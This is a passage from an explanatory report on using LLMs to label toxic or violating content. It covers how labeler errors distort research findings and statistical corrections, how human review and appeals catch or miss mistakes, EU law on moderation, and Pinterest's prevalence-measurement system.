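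The other LLMs had the same weakness to different degrees. When all seven settings flagged as many comments as people did, they flagged harmless comments with four or more forms of "you" 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as those with none. The two Claude models distorted the trend most, while Gemma 3 had no clear effect on it. On Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages, Haiku again flagged comments with "you" too often, but usually not enough to reverse a trend. In conversations between people and chatbots, it didn't flag messages with "you" too often.

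The study used only English data, and its only commercial LLMs were Claude models. It therefore shows that LLM labels can create a false finding, but not how often they do.

### Why a high kappa doesn't settle it

Kappa depends on how many labels are right and wrong. It does not depend on where in a conversation the wrong ones fall. If a labeler's 100 false positives all moved from the top of the threads to the bottom, kappa would stay the same, but a falling trend could become a rising one.

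Yue and Vance proved that, on the news comments, a labeler with a kappa of 0.9 that flagged the right number of comments could produce any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. Those limits assume that all the errors fall where they distort the trend most, which is unlikely in practice. Across the 471 trends and other patterns that the researchers measured with LLMs and classifiers, labelers with a kappa of at least 0.6 never reversed a human result or produced a significant one that human labels didn't show.

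High agreement offers some practical protection, but none of the LLMs had it on the news comments, where their kappas were between 0.10 and 0.33. A higher kappa also did not always mean a safer LLM. Haiku's 0-to-100 ratings agreed with people better than Gemma's labels did (0.31 against 0.26), but toxicity rose with depth under Haiku's ratings, while it fell under both Gemma's labels and the human labels.

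The textbook correction for known error rates can also make a false trend larger. It divides the measured trend by h − f, which restores a trend that random errors have weakened. For Haiku, h − f was about 0.46, so the correction increased a false rise from 0.93 to 2.02.

Collecting more LLM labels didn't help. Haiku's labels and human labels led to different conclusions about the trend in 70% of samples of 10,000 comments and in every sample of 100,000. Haiku's labels were more reliable for comparing the toxicity of news sites, but they still reversed 16 of the 74 pairs of sites that human labels clearly ordered.

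### A judge that leans toward "hate"

The hate speech benchmark by Becker and colleagues shows the same problem with a much more accurate labeler. GPT-5-mini matched 86.4% of the human labels on the older texts, but 748 of its 1,066 disagreements were texts that people had labeled harmless and it labeled hateful. Only 270 were the reverse, so it labeled about 12% more texts hateful than people had.

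That excess varies across texts, so it can distort comparisons. GPT-5-mini's labels differed from people's on about 6% of the texts generated by GPT-3.5 and 29% of those generated by OPT, an older Meta model. Its F1 was 0.96 for texts about Christians and 0.75 for texts about Asian people, although F1 also depends on how much hate each set contains.

This uneven error casts doubt on one of the benchmark's comparisons. In the original study, people labeled 310 of OPT's texts hateful. When Becker and colleagues repeated the study, GPT-5-mini labeled 742 hateful. When people checked 100 of the new OPT texts, they found that 36 of GPT-5-mini's labels were wrong, mostly because it had called harmless texts hateful. The change of labeler probably explains part of the increase.

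Another finding from the same labels looks much safer. GPT-5-mini labeled none of the texts from two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, as hateful, and a human check of 100 texts from each model found no mistakes.

### How labeling choices change a study's conclusions

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often LLM labels lead researchers to a different conclusion than human labels do. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 tasks from published social science, including three on hate speech. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether tweets that mention Trump are more likely to describe content moderation as a problem. For each, they ran the same statistical test on the human labels and on the LLM labels.

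GPT-4o was the best model overall. When human labels showed no significant difference, its labels showed one 26% of the time. When human labels did show a difference, its labels were wrong 36% of the time: they missed the difference in 32% of cases and showed a significant difference in the opposite direction in another 4%. The average of the 26% and 36% error rates was 31%, compared with about 50% for the smallest models.

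Completely random labels created a false difference only 8% of the time, because random errors mostly hide differences. GPT-4o's much higher rate suggests that its errors often correlated with the groups the researchers were comparing.

High accuracy didn't reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, a model reached an F1 of 0.96 and still led to the wrong conclusion for 16% of the hypotheses. Researchers could also report only the combination of model and prompt that gave the result they wanted, and they would appear to have followed normal practice. For 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination produced a significant result. Limiting the choice to the seven best models reduced that share to 70%.

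The 31% figure is a harsh measure. If human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and LLM labels give 0.06, this counts as a wrong conclusion, even though the results are nearly the same. Conclusions were least reliable near the usual cutoff of 0.05, but errors were still common well away from it. The human labels also contain mistakes, and the models are now old, so the figure is a poor estimate for current models. It is still good evidence that label accuracy alone can't justify a research finding.

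### Correcting the result with human labels

Researchers can keep the LLM labels if people also label a random sample, which shows how far off the LLM is. The best-known way to do this is prediction-powered inference (PPI). Suppose an LLM flags 20% of 99,000 unread posts as toxic. People read another 1,000 posts, chosen at random, and call 90 of them toxic. The LLM flags 210 of the same 1,000, including 80 of the 90 that people called toxic.

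In the sample, the LLM's figure is 21% and the human figure is 9%, so the LLM's figure is 12 points too high. Subtracting 12 points from the LLM's figure of 20% for the unread posts gives 8%.

| Method | Estimated share of toxic posts | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| LLM labels alone | 20% | ±0.2 points |
| Human sample alone | 9% | ±1.8 points |
| LLM labels with full correction | 8% | ±2.2 points |
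| LLM labels with weight 0.37, then corrected | 8.6% | ±1.5 points |

The estimate from the LLM labels alone appears the most precise but is the furthest from the true value. The full correction removes the bias, but this LLM makes so many mistakes that the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the human sample alone. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) warns of this problem.

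The last row reduces the weight on the LLM labels to 0.37, which gives 0.37 × 20% + (9% − 0.37 × 21%) = 8.6%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that this estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and that with a suitable weight it is at least as precise as the human sample alone. Using the LLM's probabilities instead of its final labels can improve precision further, according to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026).

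The correction works only if the human sample represents the rest of the data. A platform couldn't use posts from its appeals queue, for example, because users mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) also warns against using the same human labels to train the model and to correct it. The model will look too accurate on those posts, and the margin of error will be too small.

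A correction also can't be more accurate than the human labels it uses. In the news comments, replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as other replies when the gold label was the majority vote of all raters. With a single rater per comment, the figure was 1.63, because one person's random mistakes make the difference look smaller.

### Choosing which posts people label

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) shows why a correction matters even when labels are accurate. In the paper's simulation, a labeler was right 90% of the time, but the 95% confidence intervals based on its labels contained the true value only 40% of the time.

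Their method, design-based supervised learning (DSL), lets people label some kinds of posts more often than others, provided the researcher knows each post's chance of being selected for human labeling. A second model predicts the human label from the LLM label and other information about the post. If a person has labeled the post, the method subtracts the prediction from the human label, divides by the post's chance of selection, and adds the result to the prediction.

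Suppose the prediction for a post is 0.7, a person labels it harmless (0), and the post had a one-in-ten chance of being selected for human review. The corrected label is 0.7 + (0 − 0.7)/0.1 = −6.3. The correction is large because it also represents similar posts that nobody checked. The −6.3 is meaningless for that post, but the average of many corrected labels is right. Researchers can therefore use this method to correct a finding, but a platform can't use it to decide whether to remove a particular comment.

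Yue and Vance developed Threadsafe to measure patterns in conversations. It uses a tenth of the human labels on a varied first sample, then trains a model on them to predict how people would label every other comment. The remaining labels go, in four rounds, mainly to comments whose human labels are hard to predict and that affect the trend most. For trends by reply depth, the comments with the most effect are those far from the average depth. Because every comment's chance of selection is known, Threadsafe can correct the predictions as DSL does. On average, the corrected trend equals the trend in human labels, even if the LLM's scores are deliberately misleading.

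The researchers tested Threadsafe in simulated audits of datasets that people had already labeled in full. They measured each method's coverage, which is how often its 95% interval contained the result from the human labels. The table uses PPI++, a version of PPI that tunes the weight on the LLM labels.

| Method | Average coverage with 250 human labels (lowest) | Width of Threadsafe's interval relative to this method's |
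|---|---|---|
| Threadsafe | 95% (92%) | 100% |
| DSL | 93% (79%) | 75% |
| PPI++ | 89% (55%) | 63% |
| Human random sample alone | 90% (59%) | 51% |

The widths are for audits with 1,000 to 8,000 human labels. The other three methods in the table sampled uniformly, so their samples often included too few comments from short threads, which matter most when a researcher studies how toxicity changes with thread length.

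For reply depth, Threadsafe's typical margin of error was 1.34 points per level with 250 human labels and 0.54 with 1,000. The larger sample was enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93. Even with 8,000 labels, the margin of 0.16 was too wide to tell whether toxicity fell slightly or stayed flat. Testing whether toxic comments attract toxic replies took more labels, because people had to label both comments in each pair. On the news comments, detecting a labeler's error usually took at least 8,000 labels, and sometimes 16,000 weren't enough.

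Threadsafe's own developers produced these results and chose its settings using the same collections of comments, so an independent test would be useful. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) independently compared the older methods, PPI and DSL, on four datasets. On average, both came closer to the result from full human labeling than a small human sample did, and DSL usually came closest. But on a misinformation dataset, DSL did worse than the human sample alone, and the researchers could not explain why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

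Baumann and colleagues found less benefit in the corrections they tested, which included DSL. With 100 human labels and no LLM labels, false positives occurred about 10% of the time. Adding uncorrected LLM labels raised this to at least 30%. The corrections brought false positives back down, but they missed real differences much more often than the uncorrected mix, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone led to the fewest wrong conclusions on average.

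The two studies measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. A correction can bring an estimate closer to the human result and still leave it just short of statistical significance. A researcher who can afford 1,000 human labels should therefore analyze them alone first, and use LLM labels only if a correction makes the estimate clearly more precise.

### Which exploratory uses are safe

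Researchers can safely use LLM labels to find posts worth reading, because they will notice if a flagged post is harmless. They also need to read some unflagged posts at random to find out what the LLM misses. Researchers can also use the labels to form a hypothesis, as long as they test it with human labels before publication.

Ranking classifiers needs more care. Piot and colleagues found that rankings held up despite poor labels, but the classifiers they ranked were hypothetical and made random errors. To rank real classifiers, people should label a random sample of the benchmark and check whether the LLM's labels favor any classifier. PPI can then estimate the difference in accuracy between two classifiers, with a margin of error. If the resulting range includes zero, the benchmark hasn't shown which is more accurate.

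Prevalence estimates are safe to use after a similar correction. Pinterest already uses machine learning to help choose which posts people label for such estimates. A raw count of LLM flags is not a safe estimate, as the 20% in the example above shows.

The riskiest research use is comparing groups, periods or parts of a conversation, because a labeler's errors can easily differ between them. Yue and Vance suggest checking for this by taking only the comments that people called harmless and seeing whether the LLM's flags still show the pattern. Haiku's flags on harmless comments rose by 1.02 points per level of depth, while a single human rater's rose by 0.01. A researcher who finds such a pattern should report the corrected estimate instead of the LLM's.

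Passing this test isn't enough, because the LLM may also miss more violations in one group than in another. The human sample therefore has to include enough toxic comments from each group to compare the miss rates. To prevent researchers from picking whichever labels give the result they want, Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models and prompts in advance and reporting every combination tried.

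## What human review, notice and appeal can repair

Human review and appeals can help a user who has lost an account by mistake, but only if a person sees the case and recognizes the mistake. Using human labels to correct a research finding does nothing for that user.

### Which mistakes reach a person

A platform can have people review a decision before it takes effect, hear an appeal afterward or check a random sample.

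| Mistake | Review before action | Appeal | Random audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labeler flags a harmless post | Can prevent the harm | Can end the harm, if the user finds out and complains | Corrects only the posts in the sample |
| The labeler misses abuse | No effect, because the post never enters the queue | Can help only if someone reported the post | Finds a few cases, if the sample includes unflagged posts |

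Suppose a labeler handles a million posts a day, wrongly removes 1,000 and misses 1,000 abusive ones. If authors appeal a tenth of the wrongful removals and reviewers decide 80% of those appeals correctly, the platform restores 80 posts and leaves 920 down. Authors' appeals correct none of the misses, because authors whose abusive posts stay up have no reason to appeal. A random audit of 2,000 of the day's posts would find about two of the missed ones.

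The target of an attack therefore has to find it, report it and object if the platform leaves it up, and even that may fail. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes how the journalist in the Board's first account case got Meta to act on the two threats, which showed a bullseye over her face. She complained to Meta employees she knew, who escalated the matter twice. After the first review, Meta removed only a post that insulted her. It identified the threats in the second. The Board noted that a user without such contacts would have had no recourse.

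Users also can't appeal a decision they don't know about. An insider quoted by The Decoder said Meta's models still shadow-ban harmless content, hiding it without telling the author.

Review before action also misses the confident mistakes that a system never escalates. *LLM-C3MOD* (2025) tested a system for moderating Korean hate speech in which three LLMs decided a case whenever they agreed. They agreed on 143 posts and were wrong about 31 of them (22%). Native speakers were more likely to have disagreed about the posts the LLMs got wrong.

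### Whether reviewers correct the AI or follow it

A reviewer who sees the AI's verdict may simply accept it. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people in Germany use a copy of a social media reporting form. Each person saw ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, and had to choose the law that each illegal post broke. A third had no AI help, a third saw one suggested law with a short reason, and the rest saw arguments for and against several laws. The researchers set the AI to be right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

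Other experiments have measured the same effect outside moderation. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested fact-checkers on claims where the AI's confidence was low. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam.

| Task | What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
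| Reporting illegal posts | One suggested law and a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Reporting illegal posts | Arguments for and against several laws | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| Fact-checking | No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Fact-checking | Evidence and search results, without a verdict | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| LSAT questions | The AI's answer and explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

In the reporting experiment, the AI misled people most when its mistakes were plausible, such as when it named the law on incitement for a post that broke the law on hate speech. Showing people arguments on both sides made them much more accurate when the AI was wrong. It made them slightly less accurate when the AI was right, though that difference could have been due to chance. If the measured effects are accurate, the arguments would produce more correct answers overall if the AI were wrong more than about one time in seven. They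 also added about half a minute to a typical decision of nearly three and a half minutes.

This is good evidence that the form of the advice matters, but the comparison doesn't show how well people would have done without advice. Every test post was also illegal, so the errors in the suggestions were about which law applied. The test couldn't include the mistake that leads to a wrongful ban, which is labeling a harmless post illegal.

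The fact-checking study does include people working without the AI. Showing people the AI's verdict helped most when the verdict was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so overall accuracy didn't rise. Showing evidence without a verdict helped on the claims the AI got right and did no measurable harm on the claims it got wrong.

Human review adds little when reviewers defer to the model, which is a particular problem for platforms that escalate only uncertain labels. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, there was no clear gain, and people who saw its answers adopted a wrong one more often than not.

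People can also fail to use a good verdict. *ComplLLM* (2026) asked 232 people to judge whether conversations with chatbots were toxic. With only a recommendation based on one demographic group's labels, they were right 49.8% of the time. Adding a strong model's prediction did not help (48.2%), but pointing out specific features that the first recommendation had underweighted raised accuracy to 60.9%.

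AI advice improved human review in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which studied court rulings against people who never responded. Unassisted reviewers did worse than the AI on every legal requirement they checked. Reviewers with AI advice accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and the gains from its correct advice outweighed the losses. This supports using AI advice when reviewers have definite requirements to check, but moderators judging a disputed joke rarely do.

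Advice can also change a reviewer's biases. In *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 50 people judged disputes between customers and merchants, some of them with suggestions labeled as coming from AI. The suggestions, which the researchers had actually prepared from real moderators' judgments, reduced most of the biases toward the more powerful side but introduced one and strengthened another.

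Overruling the AI more often is not enough, because reviewers also reject correct verdicts. Suppose an LLM proposes 1,000 bans, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers behave like the people who saw explanations on the LSAT. They would stop about 24 of the wrongful bans but also cancel about 103 correct ones. Trained moderators who know the policy should do better, though they also have less time for each post.

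These experiments support showing reviewers the post, its context and the relevant rule before the label. A platform can measure how often reviewers defer to wrong labels by deliberately adding some to the queue and counting how many they accept.

### Wrongful bans at Meta

Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and her Instagram accounts in September 2026. According to The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026), she could reach only AI chatbots at Meta. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), citing CBC News, says Meta closed her appeal within minutes, told her she couldn't appeal again and never named the rule her Facebook account had broken. Meta did not respond to CBC's requests for comment.

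The reports show how Meta treated Ault, but not what triggered the ban or whether a person rejected the appeal. The rejection came within minutes, which suggests that software made the decision, though a hurried reviewer could have been as fast. Without an explanation or a reversal from Meta, outsiders can't be certain that the ban was a mistake.

Some other cases are clearer because Meta reversed its decisions. The BBC reported in 2025, according to a Slashdot summary, that Meta admitted wrongly banning some Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem. Meta often lifted individual bans after the BBC asked about them. One woman regained her dress shop's Instagram account, but Meta suspended her personal account five minutes later.

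Meta banned the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had seized the accounts, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*. Rodney sent identity documents and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but recovered the accounts only after the *New York Times* intervened. If the hackers posted the material, a labeler could have judged the posts correctly and Meta would still have punished the wrong person. Relabeling the posts would not reveal that mistake, so the appeal has to consider evidence that the labeler didn't have.

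The Oversight Board received more than 750 eligible comments about account bans. Many users said Meta had accused them of posting child exploitation material when they had not, and others described appeals that were rejected within moments. Many believed no person had been involved. The Board called the reports of rapid rejections anecdotal. People who feel wronged are the most likely to comment, so the comments show that complaints are widespread but can't show what share of bans are wrong.

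Outside commentators often offer an explanation when one is missing. In a report by CP24 (2026), the founder of a marketing agency attributed such suspensions to mistakes by Meta's automated systems. That is plausible, but it comes from someone outside the company. Automated systems also include older classifiers and tools that match known images, so a wrongful automated ban is not necessarily an LLM's mistake.

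Reaching a person doesn't guarantee a remedy either. An air passenger advocate told Global News that Meta's paid support, which promises help from human agents, couldn't find out why his page was restricted. In one of the BBC's cases, a human moderator reportedly checked a ban and upheld it.

### What a reversal rate measures

Platforms that operate in the EU have to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse as a result. The share of appeals that succeed can be very different from the share of decisions that are wrong, as these invented platforms show.

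| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Posts removed wrongly | 100 (1%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 60 | 200 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 40 | 800 |
| Reversal rate, if every appeal is decided correctly | 60% | 20% |

Platform B makes ten times as many mistakes but reverses a much smaller share of appeals, because more of the users it moderated correctly appeal. The reversal rate depends on who appeals, and people who are confused, busy or afraid may give up. Dispute bodies outside the platform hear from an even more selective group, since their users have usually kept going after an earlier rejection.

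The reversal rate also depends on how well the platform reviews appeals. If Platform B ran the same model on the same posts and rejected every appeal, its reversal rate would be zero while its error rate stayed at 10%. A high reversal rate can result from poor initial decisions, careful appeals or a generous policy of second chances. Neither figure includes abuse the labeler missed. Estimating the error rate requires a random sample of decisions, including those nobody appealed.

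### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out duties at each stage:

- **Reasons.** Under Article 17, a platform that removes or demotes a post, or closes an account, for breaking the law or its rules must tell the user why. It has to give the facts it relied on, the rule, the ways to challenge the decision and any use of automated means. Deceptive high-volume commercial content, such as spam, is exempt.
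- **Error rates.** Article 15 requires reports on automated moderation to include indicators of accuracy and the possible rate of error. Article 42 makes the largest platforms break the accuracy figures down by official EU language.
- **Complaints.** Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, which can't rest solely on automated means.
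- **Outside review.** Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified independent body. Its decision doesn't bind the platform.

People who reported a post also have the right to complain if the platform left it up, so complaints can bring some missed abuse back for review, but only if someone reported it first. Small companies are generally exempt from the duties on complaints and outside review.

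These rules apply to users in the EU, including Camille Hanson, the banned English teacher, who works from Portugal. Meta refused her a second review, but Notebookcheck notes that EU users have another way to challenge the decision. It also reports that Meta never identified the post that broke its rules. If so, the notice is hard to reconcile with Article 17, which requires reasons to be as specific as reasonably possible. Ault, who is in Canada, can't rely on the DSA.

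The DSA leaves room for weak compliance. Article 15 itself doesn't specify how to calculate an error rate, so a figure based on successful appeals could look reassuring for the reasons above. Article 20 doesn't specify how long a human reviewer must spend on a complaint or whether the reviewer may see the LLM's verdict first. A reviewer who approves every rejection could pass a superficial check without correcting any errors.

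Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies to some of the same decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Closing an account that provides a family's income plausibly qualifies, but hiding one joke probably doesn't. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or based on the person's explicit consent. In those two cases, the company must still let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

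European courts have found that a decision can be automated even when a person is formally involved. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same year, an Amsterdam appeals court ruled that human involvement in Uber's deactivation of several drivers had been little more than symbolic. Neither case concerned content moderation, but by similar reasoning, a ban might count as automated if reviewers almost always followed the LLM's label.

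### Images that no employee has viewed

Human review has another legal role when a US company reports suspected child abuse images. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. Police generally don't need a warrant to look at what a company's employee has already viewed and handed over. US appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that only software has examined.

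In United States v. Wilson (2021), an officer without a warrant opened four email attachments that Google's system had flagged but no Google employee had looked at. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the officer had gone beyond Google's search and needed a warrant. The Fifth Circuit in United States v. Reddick (2018) and the Sixth in United States v. Miller (2020) had allowed similar searches, reasoning that the software's match left police with little to discover. The Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth on this point in United States v. Maher (2024), but allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

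All four cases involved hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images. A match is very strong evidence that the file is a copy. When an LLM or classifier labels a new image, it makes a prediction, and the image may be one that nobody has seen before. This weakens the arguments for opening the file without a warrant and for reporting a person without a human check.

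Having an employee view the image before reporting it could prevent a false report and let police start sooner, but it exposes the employee to disturbing material. The labor may be affordable. Spending one minute on each of the 2.6 million reports that Meta's services sent in a quarter would take about 90 full-time reviewers, or more if many reports contain several images.

### The EFF's proposals and their cost

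In July 2026, York and McSherry published eight recommendations for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group. They want automation to help human moderators instead of replacing them. They also want users to be able to appeal and provide context, and people to decide those appeals promptly. They say companies should disclose when they use automation, regularly audit it for bias, assess its effects on human rights and hold outside vendors to the same standards. They also say lawmakers should avoid requiring automated moderation and should not dictate technical design to favor or disfavor particular speech.

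The recommendation on appeals goes further than the others discussed here. The EFF wants people to decide every appeal, and the DSA requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. The Oversight Board would prioritize human review in edge cases, especially when a single violation leads to a ban. It accepts that AI can improve appeals, but says an appeal isn't effective if the same automated process reviews the same inputs again.

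Human review takes time and money, which is a serious objection to having people decide every appeal but a much weaker one to having them decide appeals against bans. Suppose a platform acts against a million posts and bans 10,000 accounts a day, and a tenth of the affected users appeal. At three minutes each, the appeals about posts would take 5,000 hours of work a day. The appeals about accounts would take 500 hours, even at half an hour each.

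Delay can do as much harm as a wrong decision. A Calgary DJ told CTV News that he had waited about 130 days for a decision on his business account. An LLM could restore accounts that were obviously suspended by mistake within minutes and send the appeals it would reject to human reviewers. Many users would get a faster answer. However, Article 20 of the DSA prohibits deciding complaints solely by automated means, with no exception for decisions in the complainant's favor, and restoring a real harasser's account would endanger the target.

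Reviewing a ban before it takes effect raises a similar problem, because a dangerous account could keep posting while its case waits in the queue. A platform could briefly suspend the account to stop the immediate harm while a person examines the case. The Oversight Board found that Meta lacked this kind of middle option. The review would need a firm deadline, because a business suspended for months may fail before a correct decision can help it.

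## How to validate and monitor LLM labels before and during use

A reviewer can protect one user by stopping a wrongful ban, but a platform has to test an LLM labeler before launch and keep checking it afterward to find out how many wrongful bans it would cause. These tests take scarce expert time, so a platform can reasonably require fewer of them when less is at stake.

### The checks, in order

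A platform that wants LLM labels to remove posts needs to take eight steps:

1. Write down the policy, and give the same text to the LLM and to the experts who test it. Otherwise, a mismatch between them may come from the wording instead of the model.
2. Have policy experts label a gold set of posts from live traffic. A random part shows how the labeler does on ordinary posts. A second part adds rare violations and harmless posts that resemble them.
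3. Set separate limits for false positives and misses before seeing any results.
4. Test every group and language separately, using real posts as well as identity-swapped sentences.
5. Fix the prompt, the answer scale and the model version.
6. Run a trial without action. For several weeks, the LLM labels live posts and the platform records what it would have removed, while the existing system makes the decisions. People then check samples of flagged and unflagged posts.
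7. Keep auditing random samples of both once the labels take effect.
8. Decide in advance which audit result will switch the system off.

LLM labels are not fully repeatable even when the prompt and model version stay the same. Camuffo and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same prompt 100 times, asking which of two business plans was more likely to succeed. The probability it gave one plan ranged from 68% to 92%, and the variation persisted at the setting meant to remove randomness. They recommend running a fixed set of test items before and after any version change.

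A rule for switching off an LLM labeler needs a numerical threshold. Suppose a platform accepts that 1% of removals will be wrong and checks 300 random removals a day, so it expects about three mistakes. If it switches the labeler off after finding eight or more mistakes in a day, a labeler whose error rate is 1% will trigger the rule by chance about once in three months, while one whose error rate has tripled will trigger it on about two days in three. The platform also has to keep enough reviewers, or its previous system, to take over when the labeler is switched off.

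Changing a threshold shifts harm from one set of users to another. The person responsible for the policy should therefore approve the change, not the engineers who run the model or the managers whose budget depends on it. For bans, the head of appeals should also agree. Before deciding, they should see how many more harmless posts the new threshold would flag and how many more violations it would miss, broken down by group. A new prompt or model needs the same approval because it can change which posts are flagged even if the threshold stays the same. These recommendations are judgements about accountability, not research findings.

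### Pinterest's measurement system

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that includes many of these checks. Pinterest has run it daily for over a year to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks each policy. Because the labels trigger no action against posts or users, the system is an example of careful measurement and doesn't show how to enforce policies safely.

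Because violations are rare, Pinterest draws each item with a probability proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from its safety models. Suppose two images have 1,000 views each and risk scores of 0.9 and 0.1. The first is nine times as likely to enter the sample, but it counts for only a ninth as much in the estimate:

**prevalence = sum of (views × label ÷ chance of selection) / sum of (views ÷ chance of selection)**

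The label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. In three policy areas, this method made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample as sampling by views alone. The risk score affects only which items the LLM labels, so a worse safety model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. In a simulation with a badly outdated safety model, the margin of error grew by 63%, but the average estimate barely changed.

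The LLM receives each item's images and text with an expert-reviewed policy prompt, and returns a label, a short reason and a confidence rating. Samples typically range from 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area, enough to detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% from the usual level.

Pinterest launches a new measurement only after the LLM passes two comparisons. The company checks the LLM's labels against the experts' gold set, and the LLM's prevalence estimate against one from the majority vote of three human reviewers. The differences must stay within limits that vary by policy.

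Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, explain how Pinterest builds the gold set. A model estimates how closely each new item resembles those already in the set, and the experts label the least similar ones first. This brings in unusual cases, but it also means error rates on the gold set don't apply directly to the live feed. When a policy changes, the experts relabel the set under the new rules. Comparing the old and new labels shows what the change does before anyone enforces it.

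After launch, reviewers label a random part of the daily sample, and Pinterest regularly retests the LLM on new gold items to see whether it can handle new kinds of content. Pinterest also reruns the same model and prompt on an old version of the gold set. If the results change, the cause must be technical, because the posts and instructions are the same. When the weekly figure moves unusually far, an on-call employee receives an alert. The system relabels the same items, and experts examine the violations that most influenced the estimate.

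Dobi and colleagues report that the LLM cut labeling time by a factor of about 15 and cost by a factor of more than 10. Tian and colleagues report reductions by factors of 10 for time and over 30 for cost, compared with having three people review every item.

### Accuracy compared with human reviewers

Dobi and colleagues also report that the LLM's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' and its F1 within 0.5%. Those figures match GPT-4.1's results in Tian and colleagues' test on adult content, where it caught 9 percentage points more of the violations than a single reviewer did, but its false-positive rate was 20 points higher. The two differences nearly canceled out in the F1, so a platform needs a separate limit for each type of error.

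The prompt also made a large difference. GPT-5's false-positive rate was 17 points higher with a more balanced prompt than with one designed to avoid false positives.

Newer models came closer to human reviewers. The table shows how far each model was, in percentage points, from a single trained reviewer who wasn't a policy expert, with both measured against experts' labels. Pinterest keeps the underlying rates confidential.

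| Labeler | Policy A: violations caught | Policy A: harmless items flagged | Policy B: violations caught | Policy B: harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, majority vote | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Three LLM labels, majority vote | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

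The majority vote of three LLM labels did about as well as one reviewer on policy B. On policy A, it flagged fewer harmless items than one reviewer but missed more violations. Three reviewers did better than one on every measure.

None of this shows how accurate Pinterest's removals are. In 404 Media's *Pinterest Is Drowning in a Sea of AI Slop and Auto-Moderation*, the artist Tiana Oreglia complained that the site kept taking down innocuous pictures of women, even fully clothed ones. Pinterest replied that it uses both AI and people for enforcement and that a person reviews appeals. Her complaint is about the enforcement system, which is separate from the one that measures prevalence.

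### How false positives inflate a rare rate

Suppose the true prevalence is θ, the labeler catches a share r of the violations (its recall) and its false-positive rate is f. Dobi and colleagues give the measured prevalence and its bias as:

**measured prevalence = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)**

**bias = f − (1 − r + f) × θ**

When violations are rare, the false-positive rate matters most to a prevalence estimate. If 1,000 of a million views (0.1%) go to violating content, a labeler with 90% recall catches 900 of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags 999 of the 999,000 harmless views. The measured prevalence is then 1,899 in a million, or 0.19%, which is about 90% too high. Catching the other 100 violations would make the estimate even less accurate, because it would raise a figure that is already too high.

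The Rogan–Gladen correction solves the first formula for θ. Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published it in 1978 for screening tests:

**true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)**

Here it gives (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.1%, which is the true prevalence. But the result depends heavily on the value used for the false-positive rate, f. If the platform estimated f at 0.15%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.04%. At 0.2%, it would be negative. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points takes about 96,000 harmless items.

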